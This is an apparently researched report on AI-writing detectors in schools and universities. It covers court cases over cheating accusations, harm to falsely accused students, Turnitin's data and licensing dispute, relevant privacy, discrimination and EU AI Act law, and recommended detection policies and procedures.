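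His parents sued, arguing among other things that the school had not made its rules on AI clear. In November 2024, federal magistrate judge Levenson refused to order the school to raise his grade and clear his record before a full trial (*Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2024). Levenson saw no sign that the school had acted hastily and doubted that courts should second-guess discipline lighter than a suspension. The ruling was preliminary, and the family's lawyer said the case would continue (Meyer, *Judge denies motion for preliminary injunction in AI case involving Hingham student*, 2024).

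Hingham's case, like Adelphi's, began with a Turnitin flag, but it didn't depend on the flag because the school also had the pasted text, the invented books and the admission.

The University of Minnesota won a much more serious case without relying on a detector. In August 2024, Haishan Yang, a doctoral student in health economics, took an eight-hour exam that allowed course materials but banned AI. The graders compared his answers with ChatGPT's and found near-identical examples and phrasing, according to LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University’s Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025). Yang submitted a 35-page defence and had an advocate at a formal hearing, where he could question witnesses. All five panel members found that he had probably used AI. The university expelled him, which also ended his right to stay in the United States as a student.

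*U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026) reports that the panel relied on irrelevant sources, missing citations, inconsistencies in Yang's testimony and the graders' ability to recognize AI writing. A federal court dismissed one of Yang's lawsuits in October 2025, and the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion on 2 February 2026.

Yang had the advocate and the full hearing that Newby lacked, but a fair hearing can still reach the wrong result. The appeal court considered whether substantial evidence supported the panel's finding, and did not decide for itself whether Yang used AI. There is also reason to be cautious about graders' ability to spot AI writing, since admissions officers did only moderately well in the test by Isley and colleagues. The matches with ChatGPT may be better evidence, but their strength depends on how closely other students'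 answers also resembled ChatGPT's, since two correct answers to the same technical question will have some things in common.

The University of Michigan put a student on disciplinary probation for using AI to write course papers and required her to write a 1,000-word reflective essay. She sued on 9 February 2026, claiming disability discrimination and a denial of due process, and the case is still undecided. She says she has generalized anxiety disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and that staff could mistake related traits in her writing for signs of AI.

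On 28 July, the judge refused to let her sue under a pseudonym, according to the American magazine Reason. To continue, she would have to publicly link her name to the accusation, which may deter other students from suing. The order did not decide whether she had used AI or whether the university had treated her lawfully, and the court does not appear to have ruled on either question since.

### Harm without a finding

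An accusation can harm a student even if the university later drops it. Australian Catholic University (ACU) took six months to clear a final-year nursing student, during which her transcript said "results withheld". She is convinced this was part of the reason she was not offered a graduate job. Her account appears in Bergin (2025), *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, an investigation for the Australian broadcaster ABC. Another ACU student, training as a paramedic, asked for more evidence after a report rated his essay 84% AI. The university sent him a copy of the same essay without the highlighting.

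ACU staff also asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories, a practice the university says it has ended. Under ACU's guidance, *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases*, a Turnitin score should not be the only evidence for a referral. The university told the ABC that it immediately dismissed any case that rested on the score alone, but emails and documents the ABC obtained indicated that it regularly relied on nothing else. ACU stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025. It has acknowledged that some investigations took too long and said it regretted the effect on students.

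The best measurement of accused students' distress comes from a very small sample. *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* (Curtis and White, 2026) describes a survey of 771 students at two Australian universities, 22 of whom said they had faced a misconduct investigation. More than half of the 22 reported extremely severe anxiety during it, a level that about 2% of the general population reaches. Only three had normal scores for anxiety, depression and stress. Students reported more distress when the process took longer, and one who waited about six weeks had to move back home temporarily.

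Because the study included only 22 people, the true share with extremely severe anxiety could be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. The investigations covered misconduct of any kind, and some of the students may have been guilty. The study is good evidence that investigations are distressing, but it can't show how much distress a false accusation of AI use adds.

Fear of being flagged also changes how honest students write. The Maryland student now runs all her homework through several detectors before handing it in and rewrites any sentence they mark as possible AI, which adds about half an hour to each assignment. Her teacher's detector may still flag sentences that hers did not.

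Two 2026 studies suggest that such worries are common among people who post on Reddit. Gaba and De Cristofaro analysed 3,789 posts about AI in high schools, written between January 2023 and October 2024. About 77% of posts that mentioned detectors expressed negative emotion, compared with 63% of the other posts. The gap was 19 percentage points in student forums and 10 in teacher forums.

Gaba and De Cristofaro conclude that detectors cause emotional harm. But people are more likely to post about a detector if it has caused them trouble, so comparing posts can't show how students in general feel. Only 204 of the posts came from student forums, and about 65 of those discussed detectors.

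The other study, *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (Yüce, Dai and colleagues, 2026), covers about 253,000 posts and comments from 26 education forums up to April 2026. Only 17% of the discussions included both staff and students. The most common subject of these was AI detection and false accusations, at 19%. That subject and the enforcement of misconduct rules together made up almost a third of them.

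So when staff and students discuss AI with each other on Reddit, they are often arguing about cheating, which is unlikely to help students trust their teachers. The study probably overstates how often this happens, because its search terms included "Turnitin" and "GPTZero". The researchers also used an AI model to guess who was a student and who was staff, and two human coders chose the same topic for a post only 43% of the time. Neither study sampled the general population of students or teachers, and neither measured whether students trusted their teachers less after an accusation.

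### Why nobody knows how many accusations are false

There is no good count of false accusations. A detector's measured false positive rate can be used to estimate how many honest essays it will flag, but the number of false accusations also depends on how many of those flags teachers act on. Case outcomes don't show who was innocent either. A panel may dismiss a case for weak evidence even though the student used AI, or find against an honest student who kept no drafts.

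A reliable count is hard to get even for ACU, a university that journalists have investigated. Internal documents seen by the ABC recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them for AI. ACU called these figures "substantially overstated". It said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, and that AI was involved in about half of the confirmed breaches.

These two accounts don't match. If ACU had confirmed three-quarters of 6,000 referrals, it would have found 4,500 breaches, including 2,250 unrelated to AI. But the internal documents imply that only about 600 referrals were unrelated to AI. Either some of the figures are wrong, or thousands of cases ended without being dismissed or confirmed. ACU would not tell the ABC how many students it had wrongly accused.

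Complaints bodies see only a small share of AI cases. The OIA's *Annual Report 2025* records 4,234 complaints, of which 5%, or about 210, concerned academic discipline of any kind. The OIA rejected 61% of the complaints in this category. It says that its generative AI casework has not grown rapidly, but universities and student bodies tell it that AI cases are rising in universities' own procedures. The OIA suggests that students may be less likely to complain if the penalty was light or educational. Students also normally have to finish the university's own appeals process before they can complain to the OIA.

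Many accusations leave no official record. If a teacher lowers a grade on suspicion and later changes their mind, as happened in Maryland, the case may never appear in the school's misconduct figures. Surveys such as the 2023 one of American teenagers can include these students, but they rely on what students report, and some who report a false accusation may have used AI.

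## What must a school settle about law, student data and supplier contracts?

A school that checks essays with a commercial detector sends its students' work to an outside company. The contract largely determines how long the company keeps that work and what else it may do with it. In 2026, Turnitin proposed new terms for using submissions to develop AI tools, and several British universities decided to leave Turnitin even though it postponed the change. Student-records, data protection and discrimination law also limit what a school may do with essays and scores. The EU's AI Act probably does not cover detectors used on ordinary coursework, but its wording is ambiguous.

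### What the supplier receives and keeps

According to its privacy policy, Turnitin receives the student's name, email address, institution, year of study, IP address and device ID along with the essay (Turnitin, 2026). If students write in one of the company's composition tools, it may also collect their keystrokes, deletions and session times.

Turnitin's policy sets no fixed retention period. The company keeps personal information for as long as it needs it to run the service, serve "legally permissible business purposes" or comply with the law, and it may keep de-identified data after that. A student who wants an essay deleted has to ask the school, which can then ask Turnitin. The company processes data in the United States, and support staff in countries such as India, the Philippines and Ukraine may handle it too. Essays from the EU can sometimes stay on servers in Germany.

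A plagiarism-checking supplier has a reason to keep essays, because it compares later submissions with them. A supplier of AI detection needs an essay only until the detector returns a score, because the school can keep the records for any appeal. A school that buys both services from one company should therefore ask for a separate retention period for each.

Suppliers also use submissions for their own purposes. Turnitin's *US Higher Education Students Outsourcing Writing to AI at Twice the Rate* (2026) reports that 19.4% of American higher education submissions scored above 80% for AI writing, compared with 9.8% in the UK and 10.2% in Australia. Nobody can learn anything about an individual student from aggregate figures like these, but training software on the essays themselves is more contentious.

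A school may already have agreed to terms like those in Turnitin's *5A* (2025), a contract clause on the University of Ottawa's website. Under the clause, Turnitin can use submissions to improve its products and develop new ones, including AI products, as long as this does not identify the school or the student. It can train its AI detector on a school's essays only if the school has turned on AI detection and does not keep its essays in a private repository. It cannot give essays to outside AI companies to train their models. The clause also describes these uses as creating "purely statistical data", such as word counts, which hardly fits training a detector. A school with the same clause should ask Turnitin which description applies.

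According to Blackboard's *Improve EULA Workflow for Turnitin Submissions*, students accept a separate end-user licence agreement with Turnitin, and those using the Blackboard learning management system can't submit work through Turnitin until they do. Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students' work to train AI* (2026) reported that students outside the EU grant the company a perpetual and irrevocable licence to use their papers to provide and improve its services. Inside the EU, the agreement limits processing to what a public-interest task requires, such as checking academic integrity.

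### The dispute over Turnitin's user agreement

In early July 2026, Turnitin announced a new version of its user agreement. The University Times' *British and Irish Students Express Concern Over Turnitin AI Policy* (2026) quotes the disputed sentence, which would have let the company use submissions, once pooled or stripped of identifying details, for "improving or developing AI tools" and for its other products.

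Several universities complained to UCISA, a British membership body for university IT. Turnitin had planned to introduce the agreement on Tuesday 14 July but paused it after sector bodies intervened together on Monday 13 July, according to a University of Sussex staff notice, *Turnitin End User License Agreement (EULA) and AI changes* (Piatt, 2026). (One news report gives the planned date as 7 July.) Turnitin first promised 60 days of talks with its customers. By 23 July, it had ruled out any change during the 2026–27 academic year.

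Turnitin has not dropped the plan. It will redraft the agreement with UCISA, and the new version won't take effect before September 2027 (Dickinson, 2026, *A supplier shouldn't be able to rewrite who owns students' essays*). Queen's University in Canada told its student newspaper that Turnitin had also promised at least 30 days' notice of any future change (*Turnitin proposal to train AI on student work draws criticism*, 2026).

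The main objections concerned consent and copyright. Osborne Sandford (2026) pointed out in *Turnitin considers using students' submitted work to train AI tools* that students who refused the new terms would have been unable to submit work and could have failed. Dickinson, an officer of York Students' Union, argues that consent means little under those conditions. Dickinson adds that anonymising an essay protects the student's privacy but does not settle the copyright objection, because putting the essay into a training set still means copying it.

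In 2009, a US federal appeals court rejected a related copyright claim in *A.V. v. iParadigms*, holding that it was fair use for Turnitin's owner at the time to archive high school students' papers for plagiarism checking. The ruling does not settle Dickinson's objection, because it did not concern AI training and British copyright law has no equally broad exception.

Turnitin replied that it trains no generative AI model. In *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount* (Luckhurst, 2026), a spokesperson said that it does train a classifier, which identifies text that AI probably wrote and produces no text of its own. The company also said that it may use anonymised submissions to improve its detection and assessment tools. Dickinson objects that the proposed terms covered AI tools in general, so a denial about generative models does not rule out other uses. Saying that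 there are "no plans" to use essays in this way is also weaker than a promise in a contract.

The University of Glasgow appears to have won a broader assurance. Gargan (2026) reports in *University of Glasgow Assures Students No Submitted Work Will Be Used To Train AI* that Turnitin confirmed in writing that no submitted work would train AI models, and that Glasgow says its data protection agreement permanently rules this out. Taken literally, this conflicts with what Turnitin says about its classifier. But Glasgow opted out of Turnitin's AI detector in 2023, and if its terms are like those on Ottawa's website, Turnitin could not train the detector on Glasgow's essays anyway.

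Turnitin has a point in distinguishing classifiers from chatbots, because a chatbot can sometimes repeat a student's essay to somebody else and a classifier can't. Training detectors on student work might even reduce false positives, since detector companies have had little of it to learn from. But essays from before ChatGPT would be far more useful examples of human writing than essays handed in today, because nobody knows for certain whether AI wrote the newer ones.

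### Why some institutions left

The University of Southampton was the first British university to announce that it was leaving Turnitin because of the proposed terms. Its *Turnitin – Announcement of moving away from Turnitin* gives two reasons: the university had a duty to protect the work of its students and staff, and Turnitin still intended to return to the changes the following year. Southampton will not renew its contract after 2026–27. Courses that began on or after 14 September 2026 already run without Turnitin, although the university has paid for the service until the summer.

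Leaving a supplier also takes staff time. The University of Southampton's *Leaving Turnitin* told staff to stop setting up the coming year's assignments in Turnitin and wait for new guides in mid-August, about a month before term.

Newcastle University will stop using Turnitin at the end of the same academic year. According to Luckhurst, the university cited the possible use of staff and student data for AI purposes.

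The University of Westminster is leaving when its contract ends on 31 July 2027, but it does not mention data among its published reasons. One reason is that running two submission systems confuses students and leads to last-minute support calls. It also considers plagiarism checking largely ineffective against AI-written work, and describes AI detection as "probabilistic rather than conclusive", with a recognised risk of false positives. It says this risk is greater for non-native English speakers, although newer tests of commercial detectors give mixed results on that point.

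UCL partly joined them on 23 November. It will phase out Feedback Studio, Turnitin's submission and marking tool, during this academic year because of the proposed agreement, according to Times Higher Education's *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (2026).

Arcadia University in Pennsylvania gave up Turnitin's AI detector but kept its plagiarism checker. After a pilot in spring 2026, the university announced that it would keep the detector for another year, but it then let the contract lapse on its lawyers' advice, and the service stopped in June. Arcadia University's *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026) explains that the new contract would have given Turnitin a perpetual licence to use student papers to develop products, "including those that leverage artificial intelligence". Arcadia could not have revoked that licence, even after it stopped using the service.

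In July, Turnitin postponed changes to the agreement that students accept, but Arcadia objected to terms in its own contract with Turnitin, so the postponement does not settle the matter for every school. The phrase about artificial intelligence also appears, word for word, in the 2025 clause on Ottawa's website. Schools that read only about the user agreement could miss similar terms in contracts they have already signed.

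Capilano University in Canada ended its whole Turnitin licence in April, before the dispute, citing its budget, privacy, equity and doubts about how well the tool works (Capilano University's *Turnitin access ends April 30th* (2026)). Imperial College London and Loughborough University are staying for now. Aberystwyth University lobbied against the change but has a contract until July 2027 (Carrillo's *Turnitin user agreement changes postponed after Higher Education sector backlash* (2026)).

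Leaving Turnitin protects future essays more than past ones, because outside the EU its licence on papers already submitted does not expire. A university that leaves should therefore also ask Turnitin in writing to delete its students' archived papers.

### Student records in the United States

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) applies to American schools and colleges that receive federal education funding. It generally forbids them to disclose identifiable student records without consent from the student, or from a parent if the student is under 18 and not yet in college. One exception lets a school share records with an outside company as a "school official" if the company does work that school staff would otherwise do. The school must keep direct control over how the company uses the records, and the company may use them only for the purpose for which the school shared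 them.

Turnitin contracts with American schools on this basis. FERPA does not protect data that nobody can reasonably link to a student, which is why suppliers stress that they de-identify essays before using them for product development. De-identifying an essay is harder than removing a name from a database, because the text itself can contain names, family histories and medical details. Turnitin acknowledges in its policy that submissions may include sensitive personal information.

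FERPA also lets students inspect their own records within 45 days of asking, so a student can usually obtain a detector report that the school has kept. But students can't sue under the act, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that only the government can enforce it. For children under 13, Turnitin relies on the school to get any parental consent the law requires.

### Data protection and automated decisions in Europe

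The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers essays as well as names. In the 2017 Nowak case, the EU's highest court ruled that a candidate's written exam answers are personal data. UK law has kept most of the same rules.

Under the GDPR, the school is normally the "controller", which decides why and how to process the data. The supplier is normally a "processor", which acts on the school's instructions under a written contract. Turnitin describes itself as a processor. If a processor uses essays for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. Anonymising an essay is a use of personal data, so a supplier that promises to anonymise essays before training a model on them still needs a legal basis. A student's click on "accept" is a weak basis, because consent under the GDPR is valid only if the person is free to refuse.

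The GDPR also restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation receiving it "draws strongly" on it. So having a teacher make the final decision may not be enough to exempt a school from the rule. The court's reasoning might cover a panel that upholds nearly every flag without looking at other evidence, but almost certainly not a teacher who reads the drafts and talks to the student. Expulsion is surely a significant enough effect to count, but it is unclear whether a low mark for one essay is.

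The UK loosened this restriction in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations there can now make most such decisions automatically if they tell the people affected and let them respond, ask for a human review and contest the result.

### Discrimination law

Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, a school can discriminate unlawfully without meaning to. A rule that applies to everyone is unlawful if it puts people of a particular race or nationality, or with a particular disability, at a disadvantage and the school can't justify it as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. If a detector wrongly flagged second-language writers or autistic students more often, the school would have to give that justification for using it. Evidence of unequal error rates in current products is mixed, so the outcome might depend on the school's own audit, and a school that had never done one would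 be in a weak position.

American law is harder for students to use in cases of race or national origin. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination on these grounds in schools that receive federal money, but since a Supreme Court ruling in 2001, individuals can sue only over intentional discrimination. Unequal error rates alone don't show intent. Government agencies could pursue such disparities, but in April 2025 the president ordered them to give those cases low priority.

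Disability law gives American students more grounds to challenge a school. The Americans with Disabilities Act and Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act require schools to make reasonable changes for disabled students. If a college lets a dyslexic student use a writing assistant and then punishes the student because a detector flags the result, it is penalising help it approved. Schools can avoid this by recording approved tools where staff who review flags can see them. They may also need to adjust their procedures, for example by letting an autistic student answer questions in writing instead of in an oral examination. The student suing the University of Michigan also alleges disability discrimination.

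### Does the EU AI Act cover coursework detection?

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, and two of its four entries on education might apply to detectors. One covers systems whose makers intend them "to evaluate learning outcomes", and the other covers systems intended "for monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour of students during tests".

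The entry on prohibited behaviour nearly describes a detector, but it covers only behaviour "during tests". A timed online exam is a test in the ordinary sense, but an essay that a student writes at home over three weeks is not. The entry may still apply if the detector runs after the exam, because "during tests" can refer to when the behaviour took place. If a university uses one detector for both coursework and online exams, the system could therefore be high-risk only when used on the exams.

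The entry on learning outcomes fits less well, because a detector estimates who wrote an essay and does not assess what the student learned. The case for applying it is stronger if a school turns scores directly into marks. The act defines a tool's intended use as the one its supplier describes in its instructions and marketing, and Turnitin tells schools not to act on its score alone. A school that uses a detector for a high-risk purpose the supplier did not intend can take on the supplier's legal duties.

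The act also exempts a listed system that only does preparatory work and does not materially influence the decision, unless it profiles people. A supplier could claim this exemption by arguing that a flag only prompts a teacher to look more closely, but that would be hard to defend at a school where most flags lead to findings of misconduct.

The list probably covers detection on exams but not on ordinary coursework. If a detector counts as high-risk, the supplier must manage its risks, document how it works and state its accuracy, including, where appropriate, its accuracy for particular groups of people. The school must assign trained staff to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell students about its use. Public institutions must also assess its effect on students' fundamental rights before using it. A student significantly affected by a decision can ask the school to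 explain the system's role in it.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses on this list (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). A three-year contract that a European university signs now will still be running then, so it should state who will carry out the duties if the detector turns out to be high-risk.

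### Free detectors and no contract

All these arrangements fail when a teacher pastes an essay into a free website. The school has no contract with the site, so it lacks the control over the records that FERPA's exception requires in the United States, and it has no processor agreement in Europe. The site's terms may let it keep and reuse the essay, and the school won't know the site has a copy to ask about.

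Deleting the student's name beforehand reduces the risk but does not remove it. The content of a personal essay may still identify its author, and under the GDPR the text remains personal data as long as the school can link it to the student.

A result from a free detector is also poor evidence. The school probably won't know which version produced it or how often that detector flags honest students' work, and several free detectors have done very badly in tests. If a teacher uses the result to accuse a student, the school has to defend a score from a product it didn't choose.

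If a school switches off its official detector, staff may upload student essays to unapproved websites more often. One of Arcadia's original reasons for keeping Turnitin's tool was that it would reduce uploads to "unvetted sites", an advantage the university has since lost. A school without an official detector therefore still needs a rule on these uploads, and it should tell staff that pasting a student's essay into an unapproved website may be an unlawful disclosure.

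### Terms to ask for

The first term to settle is whether the school's contract or the supplier's user agreement prevails. Because Glasgow could say that the proposed user agreement would have breached its contract, it was in a stronger position than a school whose contract did not mention AI training. The contract should state that it overrides any terms students click to accept, and that the supplier can't change it without the school's signature.

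The school should ask the supplier to delete essays sent for AI detection after a fixed number of days. Thirty days would leave time to investigate technical faults. The school should keep the records it saves with each flag until the deadline for appeals has passed. When the contract ends, the supplier should delete everything and confirm this in writing.

The supplier should not reuse essays for product development unless the school opts in, and then only essays by students who have separately agreed. Refusing must not affect a student's ability to submit work. The wording should cover classifiers as well as generative models, and de-identified essays as well as named ones, because the dispute with Turnitin centred on those distinctions. Any licence should end with the contract, at least for essays the supplier has not yet used.

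The school also needs enough information to judge the scores. Each report should show the detector's version and the threshold it used. The supplier should provide false positive and detection rates by type of assignment, length and language, and describe the texts it tested. The contract should let the school run its own tests and publish the results, since some software licences restrict this.

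Turnitin promised Queen's thirty days' notice of changes to its licence, and the same notice would be a reasonable minimum for updates to the detector. Ideally, an update would be postponed until the end of term so that one version scores the whole class. If the supplier changes its data terms, the school should be able to end the contract early without paying for the rest of it. Such a clause might have helped both Aberystwyth and Southampton.

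Finally, the supplier should help when a student appeals. It should answer written questions about a disputed score within a set time, let the school show the student the full report, and keep retired versions of its detector available for as long as appeals can last. A supplier may resist keeping old versions because they cost money to maintain. If it refuses, the school should not rely on a score that nobody can reproduce by the time a panel hears the appeal. A single school may have little power to get these terms, but UCISA's members stopped a global company's new agreement the day before it was due to start, so schools will probably do better if they negotiate together.

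## What rules and alternatives can a school choose?

A school can run a detector on every essay, let staff use one only as a reason to look further, leave detection to a trained central unit, or switch it off. If it uses a detector, it needs evidence that doesn't depend on the score before it finds against a student. The alternatives to detection also lead to mistakes and cost money. Questioning students about every essay would take the example university 25,000 staff hours a year, although questioning a random sample would take far fewer. In their guidance, regulators in England and Australia favour changing the assessment over trying to detect AI.

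### Screening every essay

Screening every essay has the advantage of treating students alike. If teachers check only the essays that strike them as odd, they will mostly check students they already doubt.

Broward County's public schools in Florida pay more than $550,000 for a three-year Turnitin contract, or about 80 cents per student a year. Sherri Wilson, the district's director of innovative learning, told NPR that the software saves teachers time by scanning work, and that teachers use the results for conversation and feedback, not for grading. The district also offers International Baccalaureate and Cambridge courses, in which teachers must confirm that work is the student's own before outside examiners see it. Both programmes told NPR they don't require a detector for this, so Broward chose to use one.

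United Arab Emirates University requires its staff to run AI detection, according to Ansari. Such a rule makes checking consistent but also produces the most flags to review.

### Using a flag only as a reason to look further

Under the second policy, a score can start an inquiry but can't count towards a finding. John Grady, whose school district in Ohio pays GPTZero about $5,600 a year for licences for 27 teachers, treats a high score as "a jumping off point" for a conversation.

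The case for this policy is that a detector can be too inaccurate to prove a student used AI but still help a teacher choose which students to question. If AI wrote 5% of essays, a teacher who picked 20 at random would find one AI-written essay on average. With the detector in the earlier example, about 16 of every 20 flagged essays would be AI-written. An honest student whose essay is flagged has a short conversation and keeps their mark.

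That conversation can still be hard on students. Zi Shi, a student in the same district whose first language is Mandarin, told NPR he was disappointed to have an English assignment flagged when he had used Grammarly only to clean up his own writing. He compares detectors to a smoke alarm, which fits this policy as long as staff remember that alarms can be false.

### Leaving detection to a central unit

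A small trained team could run one detector at one threshold, keep the records and learn which assignments produce false flags. If the detector flagged 5% of essays, the example university would need about one and a half full-time staff to review them.

The team could also withhold the detector's score until the teacher has given a view of the essay, so that the score doesn't influence the teacher's judgement. This is hard to arrange when the marking screen shows the score beside the essay. However, a central team doesn't know the students and would take longer than a teacher who can ask a question after class.

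The University of Oxford controls the use of detectors centrally. Its *AI use in summative assessment* allows staff to identify suspected AI use only through marking or with a detector the university has endorsed. Oxford had endorsed none when it last updated the page, so for now the rule works as a ban on detectors.

### Switching detectors off

The University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa disabled Turnitin's AI detector in 2023, and ZHAW, a Swiss university of applied sciences, bans detection software from assessment. *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) reports that Indiana University's Kelley School of Business doesn't approve detectors because it considers them "highly unreliable".

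Unreliability is a weaker reason to avoid detectors than it was in 2023, at least for unaided human writing, which the best commercial detectors now rarely flag. A better reason is that detectors fail on edited and disguised text, where schools most need them. Carrie Cofer, an English teacher who is helping Cleveland's school district write its AI policy, told NPR that detectors are a poor use of money because students will get around them. Ansari adds that even when a detector is accurate, flagging some essays may lead markers to assume that the rest are honest.

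If a school turns off its detection software, staff will still suspect students of using AI, and some staff will paste essays into free online detectors instead. The school therefore still needs a procedure for handling accusations.

Ansari's comparison of 55 policy and guidance documents suggests that institutions with a position on detectors most often advise against or ban them. Of the 23 documents that mention detectors, 16 take that position, five treat a score as an indicator only, one relies on lockdown or invigilation, and one requires detection. The other 32 don't mention detectors.

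Those 16 documents come from fewer than 16 universities. At least three are from King's College London, two are from the publisher Springer Nature and one is from Australia's regulator. Another King's document treats detectors as an indicator. Ansari chose the sample for variety, and almost half of it is British. An AI model proposed the codes, and only Ansari checked them. The documents record what institutions have declared, which may differ from what their teachers do.

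### Do honest students lose out without detection?

The best argument against switching off AI detection is that honest students compete for marks with classmates who had AI write their essays. *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026) reports that students in recent research for England's regulator were frustrated that their universities didn't seem able to tell honest work from AI-written work.

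If AI wrote 20% of the example university's essays, a detector that caught 85% of those would cut the number undetected from 20,000 to 3,000. But a flag changes a mark only if the school can prove misconduct. The 3,000 missed essays would also come mostly from students who disguised their text well, so detection may protect honest students more from careless cheats than from determined ones.

Detection would help more if it deterred students from using AI. The Sixth Form Colleges Association's *College responsibilities in the context of public examinations of coursework* advises English colleges that announcing the use of plagiarism software can be "an effective deterrent", even without an AI detector. Ansari also writes that detection can deter some misconduct, but neither source offers any data.

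Turnitin's own figures give a little indirect evidence about whether detection deters AI writing. The share of essays it rates as mostly AI-written has risen about fivefold since its detector launched, so detection didn't stop AI writing from spreading, though it might have spread faster without a detector.

A school could run its own test of whether announcing a detector deters AI use. It could tell a random half of its classes that a detector will check their essays, then measure the gap between coursework marks and marks for supervised writing in each half. If the announcement deterred AI use, coursework marks should exceed supervised marks by less in the classes that heard it. Comparing flag rates would be misleading, because students who switched to a humanizer would look as if they had stopped using AI.

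### When the other evidence comes from the score

Under many policies, as in Turnitin's own advice, a detector's score must never be the only evidence against a student. This rule works only if the other evidence is independent of the score, but often that evidence is a teacher's feeling, formed after seeing the score, that the essay reads like AI.

A marker's suspicion that AI wrote an essay is weak evidence, even when the marker hasn't seen a detector's score. NCFE, an awarding body for vocational qualifications, funded a study in which 43 markers assessed almost 1,000 scripts. FE Week reported that supposed signs of AI writing, such as superficial answers that drift from the question, were also common in weaker students' work. Ansari describes a small experiment at two British universities in which markers' accuracy ranged from 33% to 86%.

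Bayes' rule shows how much a second piece of evidence adds:

New odds = old odds × (share of AI-written essays with this evidence / share of honest essays with it)

Both shares refer to essays that the detector has already flagged. In the earlier example, 53% of the flags that students disputed were correct, which is odds of about 1.1 to 1. If a teacher who knows the score finds 90% of the AI-written essays and 80% of the honest ones suspicious, the teacher's suspicion raises the probability only from 53% to 56%. Suppose instead that the student can't explain the essay in a well-planned conversation, and that this happens with 60% of students who used AI and 5% of those who didn't. The probability then rises from 53% to 93%. These shares are invented, but they show why a second piece of evidence can add very little to the first.

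A school can test each piece of evidence by asking whether it would look the same if the detector had scored the essay at zero. A citation of a book that doesn't exist passes this test, as does a 600-word paste in the revision history. A second detector's result doesn't pass, because it may repeat the first one's mistake. A teacher's reading can pass if a colleague reads the flagged essay among several others without knowing which one the software flagged.

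Hao describes another source of evidence, from standardized tests with fixed questions. The tester has AI models write perhaps 200 essays on each question and looks for substantial overlap with a candidate's answer. Hao considers this impractical where there are many questions or they keep changing. A school might still be able to do it for one disputed assignment, if it also checked how closely the other students' essays matched the AI ones.

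### A workable procedure

The steps below draw on the OIA's guidance to universities, with some additions. They apply to any policy that allows an inquiry to start from a detector result. Step 3 onwards also applies when an inquiry starts from a teacher's suspicion.

1. **Set the rule for each assignment.** "AI may correct grammar but may not reword sentences" is clearer than "use AI responsibly". Thirty-one of Ansari's 55 documents define categories of permitted use, from three at UCL to nine at ZHAW. The school should also tell students to keep their notes and drafts.
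2. **Fix the threshold before term.** The school decides what share of honest essays it is prepared to flag, checks the detector against its own older essays, and decides whether a "mixed" label counts. Tech & Learning's *Some AI Detection Tools Work Well, Others Fail, Says New Research* reports that Jabarian and Imas want suppliers to let schools adjust this setting, which not every product allows.
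3. **Tell the student promptly.** A short written notice gives the rule, the passages in question and the full detector report, and says where to find an adviser. The mark stays unchanged for now.
4. **Talk within about two weeks.** The teacher asks how the student wrote the essay as well as what it says, because memory of the content fades.
5. **Gather evidence on both sides.** The school asks for drafts and notes. If it compares the essay with earlier work, it tells the student which pieces it used. If it relies on a file's metadata, it explains what it thinks the data show and lets the student respond.
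6. **Close the case if nothing independent supports the flag.** The student gets written confirmation, and the flag doesn't count in any later case.
7. **Have someone new decide the rest.** The school must prove misconduct on the balance of probability. The decision explains how the panel weighed the student's evidence, and why a lighter penalty wouldn't do. The OIA considers it good practice to teach rather than punish after a minor or first offence.
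8. **Send appeals to a different person,** who can look at the evidence again as well as the procedure.
9. **Publish yearly counts** of essays scanned, flags, accusations, findings and successful appeals. The school should break these down by student group and withhold small numbers to protect privacy.

Declarations of AI use are less helpful than they look. At one British business school, 74% of students didn't complete the compulsory declaration on their coursework, according to Ansari, so the school could infer almost nothing about a student's AI use from a missing form.

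### What regulators advise

The Office for Students, which regulates universities in England, and the sector charity Advance HE gathered the views of more than 300 students and staff between June and September 2026. The regulator's report, *Making AI work for students* (2026), concludes that students can frequently use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without showing the knowledge the task should test. It adds that detectors don't "consistently and reliably identify AI use", and that universities usually can't establish conclusively whether a student followed their AI policy. It advises that assessments designed to prevent AI use will often be the most effective.

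The participants came from more than 120 institutions, so the report is good evidence of how widespread the concern is. It didn't test any detectors. Its conclusion about them is about the AI use they miss, which fits their poor results on disguised text and is compatible with the low false positive rates of the best products.

Rust (2026), in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, argues that the advice, which press coverage described as a return to traditional exams, doesn't require universities to scrap coursework. Fleming and Harrison-Graves, who work for the two bodies, list presentations, performances and practical assessments alongside exams, and say that institutions are best placed to choose. Universities could still face sanctions if their assessments fall short of the regulator's requirements, according to EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities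 to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026). McVitty (2026), in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI in education*, finds the conclusions fairly obvious and says that universities need help working out how to act on them when most have little money to spend.

Australia's regulator, TEQSA, commissioned more practical, non-binding advice. In that advice, *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence*, Lodge, Bearman and colleagues (2025) write that detecting AI use with certainty is "all but impossible". A misconduct panel doesn't need certainty, but a university that must vouch for every graduate's skills may want stronger proof than the balance of probabilities.

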